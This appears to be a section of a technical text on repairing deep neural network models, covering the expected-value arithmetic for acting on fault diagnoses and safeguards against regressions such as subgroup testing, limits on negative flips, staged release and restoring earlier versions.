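A false alarm takes up time even if the developer never changes the model. DeepFD's precision against the reference fixes was 0.19, so a developer would have to investigate about five diagnoses to find a correct one. At an hour each, the developer would spend more than four hours on false diagnoses for every correct one. Testing a repair adds computing time. The running example needed 11 runs of the repaired program to detect a gain of 0.6 points, so with two-hour runs, ruling out a useless repair would take 22 hours of computing. The repair itself may also be slow. On CIFAR-10, HUDD took nearly seven hours and Apricot more than nine days.

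A developer can weigh these costs against the expected gain. Let *p* be the chance that the flag is right, *g* the gain from the repair if it is, *l* the loss from a needless change if it isn't, and *c* the cost of the work. Measure *g*, *l* and *c* in percentage points of accuracy, so that *c* is the smallest gain that would justify the work. The developer should act if

$$p\,g-(1-p)\,l>c$$

which is the same as

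$$p>\frac{c+l}{g+l}$$

With *g* = 3, *l* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, acting on the flag is worthwhile only if the chance that it is right exceeds 1.5/4, or 0.375. A precision of 0.19 would give an expected change of −0.24 points before counting the work, so the developer should ignore the flag. With a precision of 0.4, which DeepFD reached when alternative repairs also counted as correct, the expected gain is 0.6 points, slightly more than the 0.5 needed to justify the work.

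Smaller gains require much more confidence. If a correct repair would gain only 0.6 points, as in the running example, and the other values stay the same, *p* must exceed 0.94. If the gain doesn't justify the work, a flag isn't worth acting on even if it is certainly right.

The rule depends on realistic inputs. The developer should estimate *p* from ordinary use, because a tool's precision is usually higher on a benchmark full of faulty programs. The gain should be the average attributable gain across all correct diagnoses, including those where the developer chooses a poor repair. If new errors do more harm than old ones, the developer should count each negative flip more heavily when estimating *g* and *l*. Where a single new error could kill someone, as in medical or driving software, the developer may have to reject a repair with a positive expected gain because it breaks a few critical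 cases.

### Safeguards and their costs

The most direct protection against hidden losses is to measure accuracy separately for each important subgroup. This takes more test data than people may expect. If 2% of 10,000 test photographs were taken at night, an accuracy of 80% on those 200 photographs has a sampling error of about 2.8 points, so a drop of five points could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the sampling error to one point would take 1,600 night photographs. For groups defined by traits such as race, the developer also has to collect sensitive information. Checking many groups produces false alarms, just as testing many repairs does.

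A developer can also set a limit on negative flips and reject any repair that exceeds it. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) reports that high-reliability companies need as few regressions as possible but find them hard to suppress because the outcome of an update depends on the data. The limit should allow for the flips that retraining causes by itself. If a new seed alone breaks 1.5% of the items, a limit of 1% would block nearly every retrained model, whatever the repair. The method in *Towards regression testing and regression free update* reduced the regression rate from a changed seed to 0.69% without lowering performance, so a stricter limit may be possible with additional work. For language models, *MUSCLE* trains an adapter, a small add-on to the model, that reduces negative flips and keeps most of the gain.

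Another option is to keep the old model and combine its predictions with the repaired model's, for example by averaging their probabilities. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* tried five ways of combining the two. For Apricot's repair of the face classifier, these combinations reduced negative flips, unfairness and attack success while keeping accuracy fairly high. But both models have to run on every item, and the old model's defects still affect the answers. Any limit on flips also restricts what a repair can achieve. GenMuNN would pass the strictest limit on CIFAR10S only because it changed no answers there.

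Releasing a repaired model in stages limits the number of people a bad repair can reach. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), an interview study, reports that engineers evaluate models through several stages of deployment and then monitor them in production. If a service handles 10,000 requests a day and the repaired model first receives 1% of them, a repair that breaks 5% of answers causes about five new errors a day instead of 500. Staged release also delays the full rollout and requires engineers to run two versions. Somebody still has to find out which answers were wrong, and with only five new errors a day that may take weeks.

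Changes should also be released one at a time where possible. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) studied a system that detects fake medical images and improves itself in rounds. In one configuration, the system accepted seven changes in a single round, each of which had been safe on its own. Together they reversed the balance between its two kinds of error, and it then recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes. Ten more rounds did not undo the damage. Releasing the changes one at a time would have taken longer, but it would have shown which one caused the reversal.

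The failed recovery is also a reason to make sure the last good version can be restored. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) name versioning as one of three virtues of successful deployments in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, a later account of their interviews. Saving the old weights is easy, but resuming training from the old state also requires the old code, settings and data, including any examples that the repair deleted.

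Being able to restore the old model reduces the loss from a needless change, so a developer can act on a less certain diagnosis. Suppose monitoring and a quick return to the old model reduce *l* from 1 point to 0.1 but raise *c* from 0.5 to 0.6. With a possible gain of 3 points, the change is then worth making if the chance that the flag is right exceeds 0.23, rather than 0.375. This assumes that the developer notices the damage and can reverse it. If another team has meanwhile retrained its model on the repaired model's output, restoring only the old model may break theirs, so both teams have to restore their old versions together.
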